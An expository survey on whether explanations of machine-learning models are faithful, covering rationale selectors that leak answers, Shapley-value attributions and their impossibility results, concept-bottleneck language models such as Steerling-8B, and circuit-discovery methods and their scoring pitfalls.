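A highlight can look sensible and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with negative reviews, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the output would have been "positive", but nobody could guess that from the highlight. This case worries me more than the comma, because a reader would at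 least notice that a comma is a strange reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to what people assume about a highlight. People may read it as a summary the model made before deciding, or as evidence it gathered for a decision already made. Select-then-predict models guarantee neither, because the selector may have determined the answer before the predictor receives anything. The design also reduces accuracy. On nine datasets, the version by Lei and colleagues made 7 to 160 per cent more errors than a comparable model trained on full texts.

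Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, in which the predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for a highlight that leads the same predictor to the same decision, and the system checks that it does. The selector can no longer determine the answer, and accuracy doesn't suffer. Many highlights may pass this check, so Jacovi and Goldberg choose among them by asking why the model gave one answer rather than another. In one example, a model classified a news story about a fault in Siemens phones as technology when the correct category was business. The model got it right when given only the body of the story, but adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought the error back.

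That is useful to someone debugging the model, but the check shows only that the highlight is enough to produce the decision, which is also what researchers' sufficiency scores measure. For example, a predictor that reads the whole film review might output "negative" because of "Iran" and also output "negative" when given only "disappointed". "Disappointed" would then pass the check even though it was not the reason for the decision.

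### Detecting and closing the leak

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used an existing method called L2X to classify images of handwritten digits. L2X trains two models together: a selector, which chooses pixels from the image, and a predictor, which classifies the image from those pixels alone. When the selector could pass on only one pixel out of 784, the predictor was right 96.0 per cent of the time. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit, so the selector must have identified the digit and signalled it to the predictor through the pixel's location.

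They also proved that this is optimal under the training objective. If the input determines the correct label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under joint training with a penalty on length selects at most one feature. The digit images have 784 pixels, more than enough to signal each of the ten digits with a different pixel.

Jethani and colleagues tested the highlights with a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, which they trained on images with randomly hidden pixels. A fresh predictor trained on the highlights would have learned the code too, and so would not have exposed it. EVAL-X learned what visible pixels indicate about the digit, but had no opportunity to learn a particular selector's code. Given the pixels L2X chose, it identified the digit correctly 11.4 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. EVAL-X was a fully independent check, since it played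 no part in producing the highlights.

Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X and then trains a selector to work with it. It scored 93.8 per cent with its own predictor and 86.7 per cent with EVAL-X, but EVAL-X is a less independent check here because REAL-X in effect trains against a copy of it. Better evidence comes from artificial data in which the researchers knew which variables mattered. These data included a switch, a variable that determines which other variables affect the outcome. Their medical example is a blood test for heart injury whose result determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. REAL-X selected the switch every time, while jointly trained methods selected it between 24 and 62 per cent of the time. The joint methods can leave it out because their choice of other variables already reveals its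 value to the predictor.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) return to joint training but try to stop this leak by changing how it treats the features that the selector leaves out. Earlier methods usually set them to zero, and a zero is easy to use as a signal. Hide&Seek replaces them with random values from the data. Leakage would be impossible if those values came from the correct distribution given the selected features, but that distribution is hard to estimate. In practice, Ellinson and colleagues draw each feature separately and rely on experiments to show that the leak has gone. In a typical run on artificial data, Hide&Seek identified the switch in every case, compared with about 51 per cent for INVASE, an older method.

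They also used real records of credit card customers with artificial outcomes, so they knew which features mattered. In the three settings with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87 to 96 per cent of the features that mattered. However, 28 to 39 per cent of the features it selected did not matter, so a method can close the leak and still select irrelevant features.

The same gap appears in written explanations. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes models trained so that a formal checker's verdict can be recovered from their internal representation of a written rationale. On programming tasks, the recovered verdict matched the checker's almost perfectly, but the rationales were unusable.

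### Dividing the output by axiom

The other type of guarantee leaves the model alone and applies a formula to its outputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1951 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a model with *n* inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

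where *N* is the set of all inputs. The bracket is the change in output when *i* joins the inputs already present, and the fraction averages it over every order of arrival, as in the Wells Fargo method for loan notices.

Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four axioms. The shares add up to the difference between the output with all inputs present and the output with none (efficiency, or completeness). Two inputs that always make the same difference get equal shares (symmetry). An input that never makes a difference gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two (additivity). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a similar theorem for model explanations, and their method, SHAP, became one of the most widely used. One of their conditions, consistency, is that an input's share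 must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

The theorem shows that only one solution satisfies the axioms for a given *v*, but somebody still has to choose *v* by deciding what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose a lender's network calculates a risk score as 20 plus the applicant's debt, in tens of thousands of dollars, multiplied by the age of their car in years. An applicant with a debt of $40,000 and a ten-year-old car scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 and is rejected because the cutoff is 50. The lender replaces an absent input with the value from the form of some approved reference applicant.

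Let that person owe $10,000 and own a two-year-old car, which gives a score of 22. Switching only the debt to the rejected applicant's value gives 28, switching only the car gives 30, and switching both gives 60. The shares are

$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(28-22) + \tfrac12(60-30) = 18, \qquad \phi_{\text{car}} = \tfrac12(30-22) + \tfrac12(60-28) = 20.$$

They add up to 38, the difference between the two applicants' scores, and the car is the main reason. Other reference applicants give other answers:

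| Reference applicant | Reference score | Share of debt | Share of car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 debt, 2-year-old car | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| $10,000 debt, 8-year-old car | 28 | 27 | 5 |
| $40,000 debt, 2-year-old car | 28 | 0 | 32 |

All three rows satisfy every axiom. In the last row, debt gets no share because the two applicants owe the same amount. But if the rejected applicant halved her debt, her score would drop to 40 and she would get the loan.

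Averaging over many reference applicants avoids having to choose one. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes two common ways to do this. The marginal version fills in absent inputs with values from the data as a whole, while the conditional version uses only values that fit the inputs present. The marginal version can feed the network absurd combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. According to *shapr* (2025), a guide to software for the conditional version, this leads to misleading conclusions when inputs are strongly related.

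The conditional version has a worse problem if the aim is to describe the computation, because it can give credit to an input the network ignores. Suppose a network uses income and ignores postcode. Knowing someone's postcode still changes their expected income, and therefore the network's expected output, so postcode gets a share of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warned in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) that the conditional version can produce counterintuitive results, and they proved a uniqueness theorem for the version with a single reference. Even so, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

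Recent work thus keeps the formula, but some of it is more careful about what the shares mean. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a checklist for reporting results, treats most attributions as associations relative to a chosen reference distribution. To interpret them as the effect of changing an input, researchers need further assumptions, which they rarely state and which are true even less often.

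### What the shares leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who has only the shares can tell how the model would respond to a change in one input. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of additivity, including SHAP and a popular alternative called Integrated Gradients. Suppose a user applies some rule to the shares to decide between two hypotheses, such as "a higher value raises the output" and "a higher value lowers it". Let the specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and the sensitivity its worst-case chance when the second is. Then

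$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin toss does equally well.

In the simplest case, with one input and one reference value, completeness requires the input's share to equal the difference between two outputs. If the risk score is 28 for the two-year-old reference car and 60 for the applicant's ten-year-old car, the car's share is 32. That share would be the same in a network where the score rises steadily with the car's age and in one where it peaks at 70 for a nine-year-old car and then falls, even though in the second network a car one year newer would raise the applicant's score. The proof generalizes this by keeping the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and altering it elsewhere until the share takes any chosen value.

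The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to allow such alterations, including neural networks of moderate size. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the shares do reveal the effect of each input. Because the theorem concerns the worst case and training doesn't produce arbitrary networks, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied individual inputs to see how the outputs changed, and compared the results with the shares. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

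Later work has extended the impossibility result. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by, roughly, how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. They conclude that explanations of single decisions by complex models provide no "tangible information whatsoever" unless the developer also discloses something about the model, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change. This conclusion is too strong, because by their definitions an explanation can rule out some functions without making the remaining set less complex. But the result does put the burden on the developer to say what else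 is true of the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are closely related, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If debt and monthly repayments carry nearly the same information, equally accurate networks may rely on either one. A faithful ranking will then change when the lender retrains the network, and a stable one will be wrong about some of the networks. The lender can avoid this by leaving the two inputs unranked, but the ranking is then incomplete. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make equivalent predictions and still receive quite different attributions. This disagreement between models is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about borrowers in general, but less so for an auditor of one particular network, because networks that compute differently ought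 to have different explanations.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This can take many runs of the model. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing any of ten pixels by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. But the lender needs to run the network only once to find out whether halving the applicant's debt would get her the loan.

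## Models in which the explanation is part of the computation

One response to these results is to stop explaining opaque models and build models that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. She argued that if a separate explanation matched a complex model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the complex version. So the explanation must be wrong about some cases, and the people relying on it can't tell which. Rudin considers that too risky for high-stakes decisions such as medical ones. She also denies that a readable model has to be less accurate. Madsen and colleagues summarize this school of thought as the belief that only models designed to be explained can be explained.

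A person can follow a small decision tree's whole calculation from input to decision, but nobody can do this for a network with billions of weights. Engineers can instead make one stage of a large network readable and route the prediction through it.

Koh and colleagues gave this idea its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. A second network predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. The models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and accuracy rose substantially when someone corrected mistaken concepts before the final step. The argument that these models are faithful resembles the one for select-then-predict models. As *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) puts it, everything that reaches the output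 passes through the concepts, so the concepts should explain the prediction well.

### Steerling-8B

The most ambitious version of this design is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built.

No existing list of concepts was broad enough to cover a language model's training text, so Steerling-8B's developers built one. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with words and phrases, which gave about 14 million different tags. They then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. Nearly all the labels are topics, broad or narrow, and the rest cover tone, references to demographic groups and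 matters relevant to AI safety. Finally, they trained a smaller model to label the full training text, about 11 billion passages. The labels therefore had meanings before Steerling-8B existed.

The body of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. At each position in the text it produces an activation *h*, which an ordinary model would pass straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into parts:

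$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here *k*<sub>i</sub> is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how active named concept *i* is, and *K*<sub>i</sub> is a vector that the model has learned for that concept. The second sum does the same for 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels and let the model represent patterns that are not in the library. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. After the later stages of training, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts are active at once.

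The output layer scores each candidate word *y* by multiplying *h* by a vector *W*<sub>y</sub> and adding up the products. Since this step is linear, the score splits in the same way as *h*:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers, *h* is (3, 2), and the vector for the word "goal" is (2, 1). The score for "goal" is then 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and it might divide like this:

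| Part | Activation | Learned vector | Product | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "football" | 0.8 | (2.5, 0.5) | (2.0, 0.4) | 4.4 |
| "news reporting" | 0.5 | (0.4, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| an unknown concept | 0.5 | (0.6, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.5) | 1.1 |
| residual | | | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| total | | | (3.0, 2.0) | 8.0 |

The explanation for "goal" is that "football" contributed 4.4 points, more than everything else combined. It also correctly predicts that halving the activation of "football", while leaving the other parts alone, will lower the score by exactly 2.2.

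However, the parts always add up to *h*, whatever the concepts are, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If an engineer replaced the "football" vector with random numbers, the residual would change to make up the difference and the total would still be 8. The concept terms mean something only because of how Guide Labs trained the model. During training, the team randomly suppressed the residual and, much of the time, replaced the model's own concept predictions with the correct labels, so the model had to learn to produce words from concepts.

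### Five conditions

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. It groups the first three under causal faithfulness and the other two under semantic faithfulness.

| Condition | What it requires | What establishes it in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | The architecture, given suitable training |
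| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance | Algebra for edits to the concept layer, measurement for others |
| Validity | The intervention puts the model in a kind of state it met in training | The training procedure |
| Interpretation | Each label accurately describes what its concept encodes | Measurement |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the residual is reported | Measurement |

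The architecture comes closest to guaranteeing nativeness, but the residual complicates even this condition. When "football" is turned down, the score for "goal" falls by 2.2 only if the residual stays fixed. If the residual is recalculated as the remainder, it grows by the amount that "football" lost, and the score stays at 8. Both procedures are consistent with the equation. The claim that "football" contributed 4.4 points is therefore true relative to one kind of intervention, much as a Shapley value is true relative to a reference applicant.

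Agreement is exact at the concept layer because only multiplication and addition follow it. But the layer accounts for 4 per cent of the model's parameters, and most of the others come before it. The equation does not describe how the transformer computed an activation of 0.8 for "football", or what would happen if someone intervened earlier.

Guide Labs does intervene earlier when it steers the model's output towards a chosen concept. It adds the concept's vector to the activations in several of the transformer's layers, and later layers transform the result. In the first test, a language model graded the output from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 and 1.59, a better combination. Roughly a third of concepts, the less common ones, never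 became active at any steering strength the team tried.

The team diagnosed a failure of validity, because the model had never encountered an added concept vector during training and so had not learned to respond to one. After four short phases of training on such additions, within a longer run, steering scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. This raised the combined score to about the level of the earlier result for prompting. A model can therefore have a concept built into its final step and still respond poorly when someone tries to steer it with that concept.

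### Making a missing word familiar

Validity also matters for explanations that name words in the input, because deleting a word to test the explanation leaves a gap that may itself affect an ordinary model's output. Steerling-8B was trained to recover missing words in texts where a random share of the words had been replaced by a special mask symbol, so an input with a missing word resembles its training data.

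Madsen and colleagues had already described a way to do this with existing models. Without changing the model's architecture, engineers fine-tune it on texts with randomly masked words, and this training makes the deletion test fair. They can then search for the highlight that does best on the test. The training makes faithfulness easier to measure, which is a more modest and probably sounder aim than guaranteeing that any particular explanation is faithful.

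Masking a word is not the same as removing it, because the model can still tell that a word belongs there and can often guess which one. If someone masks "York" in "New York City", the output may barely change because the model can infer the word from its neighbors, even if it used "York" when the word was there.

Guide Labs scores words with Integrated Gradients, the method from the previous section, rather than by masking them one at a time. The method moves in small steps from the vector for the mask to the vector for the actual word and adds up how the output responds. Only the two ends of this path are states the model was trained on, although the team describes the whole path that way. A vector halfway between the mask and "income", for example, does not represent any word. Bilodeau and colleagues' result still applies, because it covers Integrated Gradients with any baseline, including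 one the model saw in training.

### What the labels leave to measurement

In the worked example, the concepts supply 6.5 of the 8 points, a coverage of 81 per cent. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs calculates coverage as the non-residual share of the total absolute size of the named, unknown and residual contributions. The average was 87.6 per cent before instruction tuning and 89.3 per cent after it. This measure counts unknown concepts as covered, so if the example is typical, much of the covered share has no readable label.

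In an experiment with a smaller model, Guide Labs secured 100 per cent coverage by definition by removing the residual, but accuracy on a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage fell from about 36 to 31 per cent. Guide Labs decided to keep the residual, and pointed out that the perfect score had been "true by construction, not a sign of a better decomposition". The same caution applies to any criterion that a designer can satisfy by removing the place where failures would appear.

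It is harder to judge from the published figures whether the model detects the right concepts. The error in predicting concepts was 0.002, where 0 is perfect, but this is an average over all 33,732 concepts, and almost all of them are absent from any given passage. When Guide Labs tested its labelling model, it scored about eight predicted concepts per passage. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.0023, so the low figure is weak evidence that the model recognises concepts.

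Guide Labs used human annotators to check the labels. Nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the labels. Each list contained words that were unusually common in passages carrying that concept's label. The annotators judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, borderline in 27 per cent and incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the lists on a scale from 1 to 5. The library's own labels averaged 3.98, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the labels of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

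The study is well designed and shows that the library's labels are usually sensible names for groups of passages. But the annotators never saw anything from the model, so the study does not show that the vector Steerling-8B learned for "football" is about football. More direct evidence comes from a test that takes the words whose scores each concept's vector raises most. A language model graded how well those words matched the label on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that many of the words are off topic and 4 means that most of them fit. The average was 3.8. That average is respectable, but an auditor who cares about a particular concept would have to examine it individually.

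### When "sports" also carries gender

A concept may encode other information even when its top words all match its label. Researchers call this concept leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues examined it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one of their experiments. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, but the bottleneck had only two concepts, each for a single digit.

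Suppose a bottleneck model must label digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If the concepts are plain yes-or-no answers, the final classifier can get 3s and 4s right but must guess on the other eight digits, four of which are odd and four even. If all ten digits are equally common, it can be right at most 60 per cent of the time. But bottleneck models usually pass on probabilities. A 9 might get a 2 per cent chance of being a 4, and a 1 only a 0.02 per cent chance. These differences carry information about the digit's shape, which the classifier can learn to use to tell 9s from 8s, even though its explanation would mention only 3s and 4s.

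Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. A model with this concept might score job applications from a man and a woman who both mention a tennis club. If the concept's activation is 0.9 for him and 0.6 for her, and full activation adds 2 points to the score for "interview", the explanations will attribute 1.8 points of his score and 1.2 points of hers to sports. Both numbers are correct, because switching the concept off would lower the scores by exactly those amounts. All three conditions of causal faithfulness hold, but a reader who sees only the label "sports" can't tell that the 0.6-point difference comes from gender.

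The distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness shows where the error is. The explanation gives the arithmetic correctly but mislabels the number, and a reader needs both the arithmetic and the label to be right. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the general point that even when a concept can be predicted from a value, that value may also contain other information.

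Several remedies reduce leakage. The most obvious is to pass on yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the data than one would expect. Making the concepts uncorrelated did not solve the problem either. Guide Labs relied partly on substituting correct labels during training, since the model cannot encode extra information in a label it did not produce. In a small experiment, phasing out these substitutions entirely lowered the score for how well labels matched top words from about 3.7 to 2.6. The team still phased them out late in training the full model, because no correct labels exist when people use it, and did so without a similar drop in the match.

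*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the view that leakage is a fault. A list of concepts written by people will rarely contain everything a task requires, and a model that also uses information missing from the list may be more accurate. But undeclared information is a problem when somebody will rely on the explanation. An auditor could look for it by comparing applications that mention the same sports but differ in the applicant's gender. The decomposition identifies the number to compare, but the auditor still has to make the comparison.

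### What the design costs

Steerling-8B partly supports Rudin's claim that readable models need not be worse. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power averaged 57.8. The gap was wider after instruction training, when it scored 33.6 per cent on a somewhat different set of tests and five comparable models averaged 45.4.

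These models differ in so many ways that the concepts alone can't be blamed for the gap. Guide Labs therefore trained many smaller models, with and without the concept layer, across a wide range of computing budgets. The penalty from the layer did not grow with scale. The team acknowledges that this comparison somewhat favors the layer, because the full library handicaps the smallest models and makes the improvement with size look steeper. Still, it is good evidence that a concept layer need not become impractical in larger models.

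### Programs that a solver runs

A written explanation can also be part of the computation. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lyu and colleagues, a language model translates a question into a program with plain-language comments. A solver, which is ordinary software that follows explicit rules, then runs the program to get the answer.

Suppose a language model is asked, "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils. How many are left?" The model might write a program that multiplies 3 by 12 and subtracts 5, and a solver would run it and return 31. The answer follows from the program, so if someone changes the 12 to a 10, the solver will return 25. When a language model writes out ordinary step-by-step reasoning, its final answer doesn't have to follow from the steps.

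The guarantee applies only once the program is finished, so it does not cover how the language model chose that program. A program consisting of the single line "answer = 31" would satisfy it equally well. As with the comma that stood for a bad film review, the answer would have been settled before the readable part began. That program would look suspicious, but a more worrying one might score a loan applicant on income and debt, with weights that the language model chose because the applicant's name suggested a particular ethnic group. The program would accurately describe what the solver did without mentioning the name.

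Madsen and colleagues describe a related problem with modular networks, which answer a question by chaining together smaller networks with names such as "find" and "filter". The chain is readable, but each part is itself a neural network, and there is little guarantee that it performs the operation it is named after. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem where the solver runs ordinary code, because training does not change what a minus sign means.

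### Readable to whom

A transparent model can also mislead without containing any error. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding. They cite a study in which people shown a decision tree tended to pick the top feature as the most important, which it need not be. For example, a lender's tree might first split applicants by whether their car is more than five years old, then reject anyone with a debt above $30,000 on both branches, so the car's age would be the top feature but would not affect any decision.

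The size of an explanation is another obstacle. Sokol and Vogt note that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, while Steerling-8B can divide the score of a single word among 160 concepts and a residual. They also observe that a simple linear formula doesn't help if its inputs are unintelligible. Readers face this problem when they see the contribution of an unknown concept.

Designers of such models have some good replies. Sokol and Vogt report Rudin's reply that an explanation of a large model can stay small by showing only the relevant part. A rejected applicant, for example, needs to see only one path through the tree. Guide Labs likewise adds up contributions over a passage and ranks them, so that a reader can start with the largest. The company offers "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

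These replies are fair, and misreading an explanation does not make it unfaithful, but shortening it can. A list of the five largest contributions is accurate as a list, but the claim "the model chose this word because of football" may be false if a hundred small contributions together outweigh football. Guide Labs hopes that future systems will turn the decomposition into ordinary sentences, which someone would then have to check against the numbers.

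## Circuits and components chosen because they reproduce the output

Few engineers build networks to be readable, so most researchers have to look for explanations inside existing networks, often by searching for the circuit behind a particular behaviour. They usually keep the parts that the output depends on and drop the rest. The resulting circuit will reproduce the output well because they chose it for that, but the network may still produce the output in some other way.

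### How a circuit is found

A competent language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit for this behaviour, researchers represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as the attention heads that move information between positions in the text, and whose edges carry one component's output to another. They also need a corrupted prompt, for example one with the names swapped so that the right answer is "John".

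*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. As Sawant and Krejčí describe it, the algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the normal signal with the one from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge and moves on. The edges that survive are the circuit. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

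$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the intact model gives to the next word *y*, and *q*(*y*) is the probability after the replacement. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had already found by hand. That was a useful check on the automation, but the researchers had relied on the same kind of intervention, so any fault in it could have affected both sets of circuits.

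Testing edges one at a time is slow, so a newer method, EAP, estimates the effect of every edge at once from how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each signal. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging that sensitivity over several points, as Integrated Gradients does for input words. Other methods train a mask that switches edges on and off. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery.

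Researchers then report how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a common form of the score:

$$F = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}.$$

*Y* measures performance on the task, such as how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". If *Y* is 4 for the intact model, −2 when every edge carries its corrupted signal, and 3.1 for the circuit, then *F* = 5.1/6 = 0.85. People call *F* the circuit's faithfulness.

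ACDC keeps an edge because removing it changes the output, so a high faithfulness score mainly confirms that the search worked. The score would be more impressive if the circuit had been chosen on other grounds. The overlap between selection and evaluation is plainest in *MechRL* (2026), which rewards an agent for faithfulness as it learns to delete edges, then uses the same score to define success. The trained agent also found a high-scoring circuit for a behaviour outside its training, which is good evidence that it has learned to search but doesn't show that the score is the right thing to search for.

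### Effects that are only noise

Suppose a network has 1,000 components and none of them affects the behaviour. A researcher measures the effect of removing each one on a sample of prompts, and the measurements vary by chance. A component picked in advance would show an effect more than 3.2 standard errors above zero only about once in 1,500 tries.

The researcher, however, picks the component with the largest effect. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the chance that all 1,000 measurements fall below *m* is Φ(*m*)<sup>1000</sup>, where Φ(*m*) is the chance for a single one. This reaches one half at about *m* = 3.2. The average of the largest measurement is

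$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 1000\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{999}\,dx \approx 3.2,$$

where φ is the normal density. The winning component therefore typically looks highly significant although it does nothing. If the researcher keeps the top 20, their measured effects will average about 2.4 standard errors. Errors measured on the same prompts are usually correlated, which tends to make these figures smaller but does not remove the problem. Nor does it disappear when some components really matter, because the selection still favours those that were lucky on that sample.

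Testing the winning component on fresh prompts solves this. Its average effect on a new sample is zero, because the new errors are independent of the old ones. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the original sample and require stronger evidence. To keep the chance of any false discovery among the 1,000 components below 5 per cent, each must pass at a significance level of 0.05/1,000, which requires an effect of about 3.9 standard errors.

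Shi and colleagues devised formal hypothesis tests for whole circuits in 2024. The tests check whether the circuit preserves the behaviour on its own, whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit, and whether the circuit contains parts it does not need. The second test is a valuable addition because the rest of the network might also be able to produce the behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also repeats the search for a circuit on different samples to see whether it finds the same one.

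None of this shows whether the score measures the right thing. If a thermometer always reads three degrees too high, repeated measurements will average out the random errors but not the extra three degrees.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

To test a circuit on its own, researchers have to replace the signals it would normally receive from the rest of the network with substitutes, such as signals from another prompt, average signals, or zeros. The circuit may then run on inputs it would never receive in normal use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "context distortion" in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and examine whether it can give the worse of two circuits the higher score.

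They used separate prompts for finding circuits, scoring them and testing them, so reused data cannot explain their results. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size by a faithfulness score based on KL divergence, and by how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on the test prompts. For one task, they counted valid answers instead of matching ones. On four tasks in pretrained language models, with four discovery methods including ACDC and EAP-IG, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the test in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs.

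Those figures come from the mildest replacement, which uses signals from other prompts, and the circuits that the score wrongly ranked higher were only about one or two percentage points worse on average. Some disagreement of that size is unsurprising, because a tiny shift in probabilities can flip a close answer. The losses were much larger when signals were replaced with zeros. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues made new circuits by swapping parts in and out of published ones. On a task that requires a model to complete a year with a later one, the score did no better than chance. It ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4 per cent of pairs, and those circuits were worse by an average of 25.5 points.

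They also used small models whose mechanisms were known in advance. In one of these, again with zeros, an altered circuit scored better than the real mechanism in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. These better-scoring altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average. Changing the scoring formula did not remove the problem. In thousands of comparisons, the worse circuit scored better under each of three different formulas.

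To test whether the replaced signals caused the misrankings, they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking and also worked on prompts not used to find it. In 60 cases, restoring the inputs to about 5 per cent of the eligible receiving components was enough. But the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair, and a similar search might also turn correct rankings into wrong ones. Another weakness is that the test of behaviour replaces signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. So the experiments give strong evidence that the ranking depends on the replacement, but weaker evidence about which circuit is closer to the real mechanism.

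To avoid relying on a few replacement values, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as patching-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance for every replacement that can arise from a continuous range of inputs. It certifies this by mathematical verification. The guarantee is much stronger than a good average score, but it covers only the chosen reference inputs, range and tolerance, and it still establishes only that the circuit reproduces the output.

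### Dividing the weights into removable parts

Circuits usually consist of components that the architecture supplies, such as attention heads, though a computation may be spread over several of them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead divide the weights themselves. They split each of 24 weight matrices in a small language model into simple parts plus a remainder:

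$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Each part responds to one pattern in its input, *V*<sub>c</sub>, by writing one pattern to its output, *U*<sub>c</sub>. A separate network predicts each part's causal importance, *g*<sub>c</sub>, at every position in a text. An importance of 1 means removing the part would change the model's output, and 0 means removing all or some of it should have no effect.

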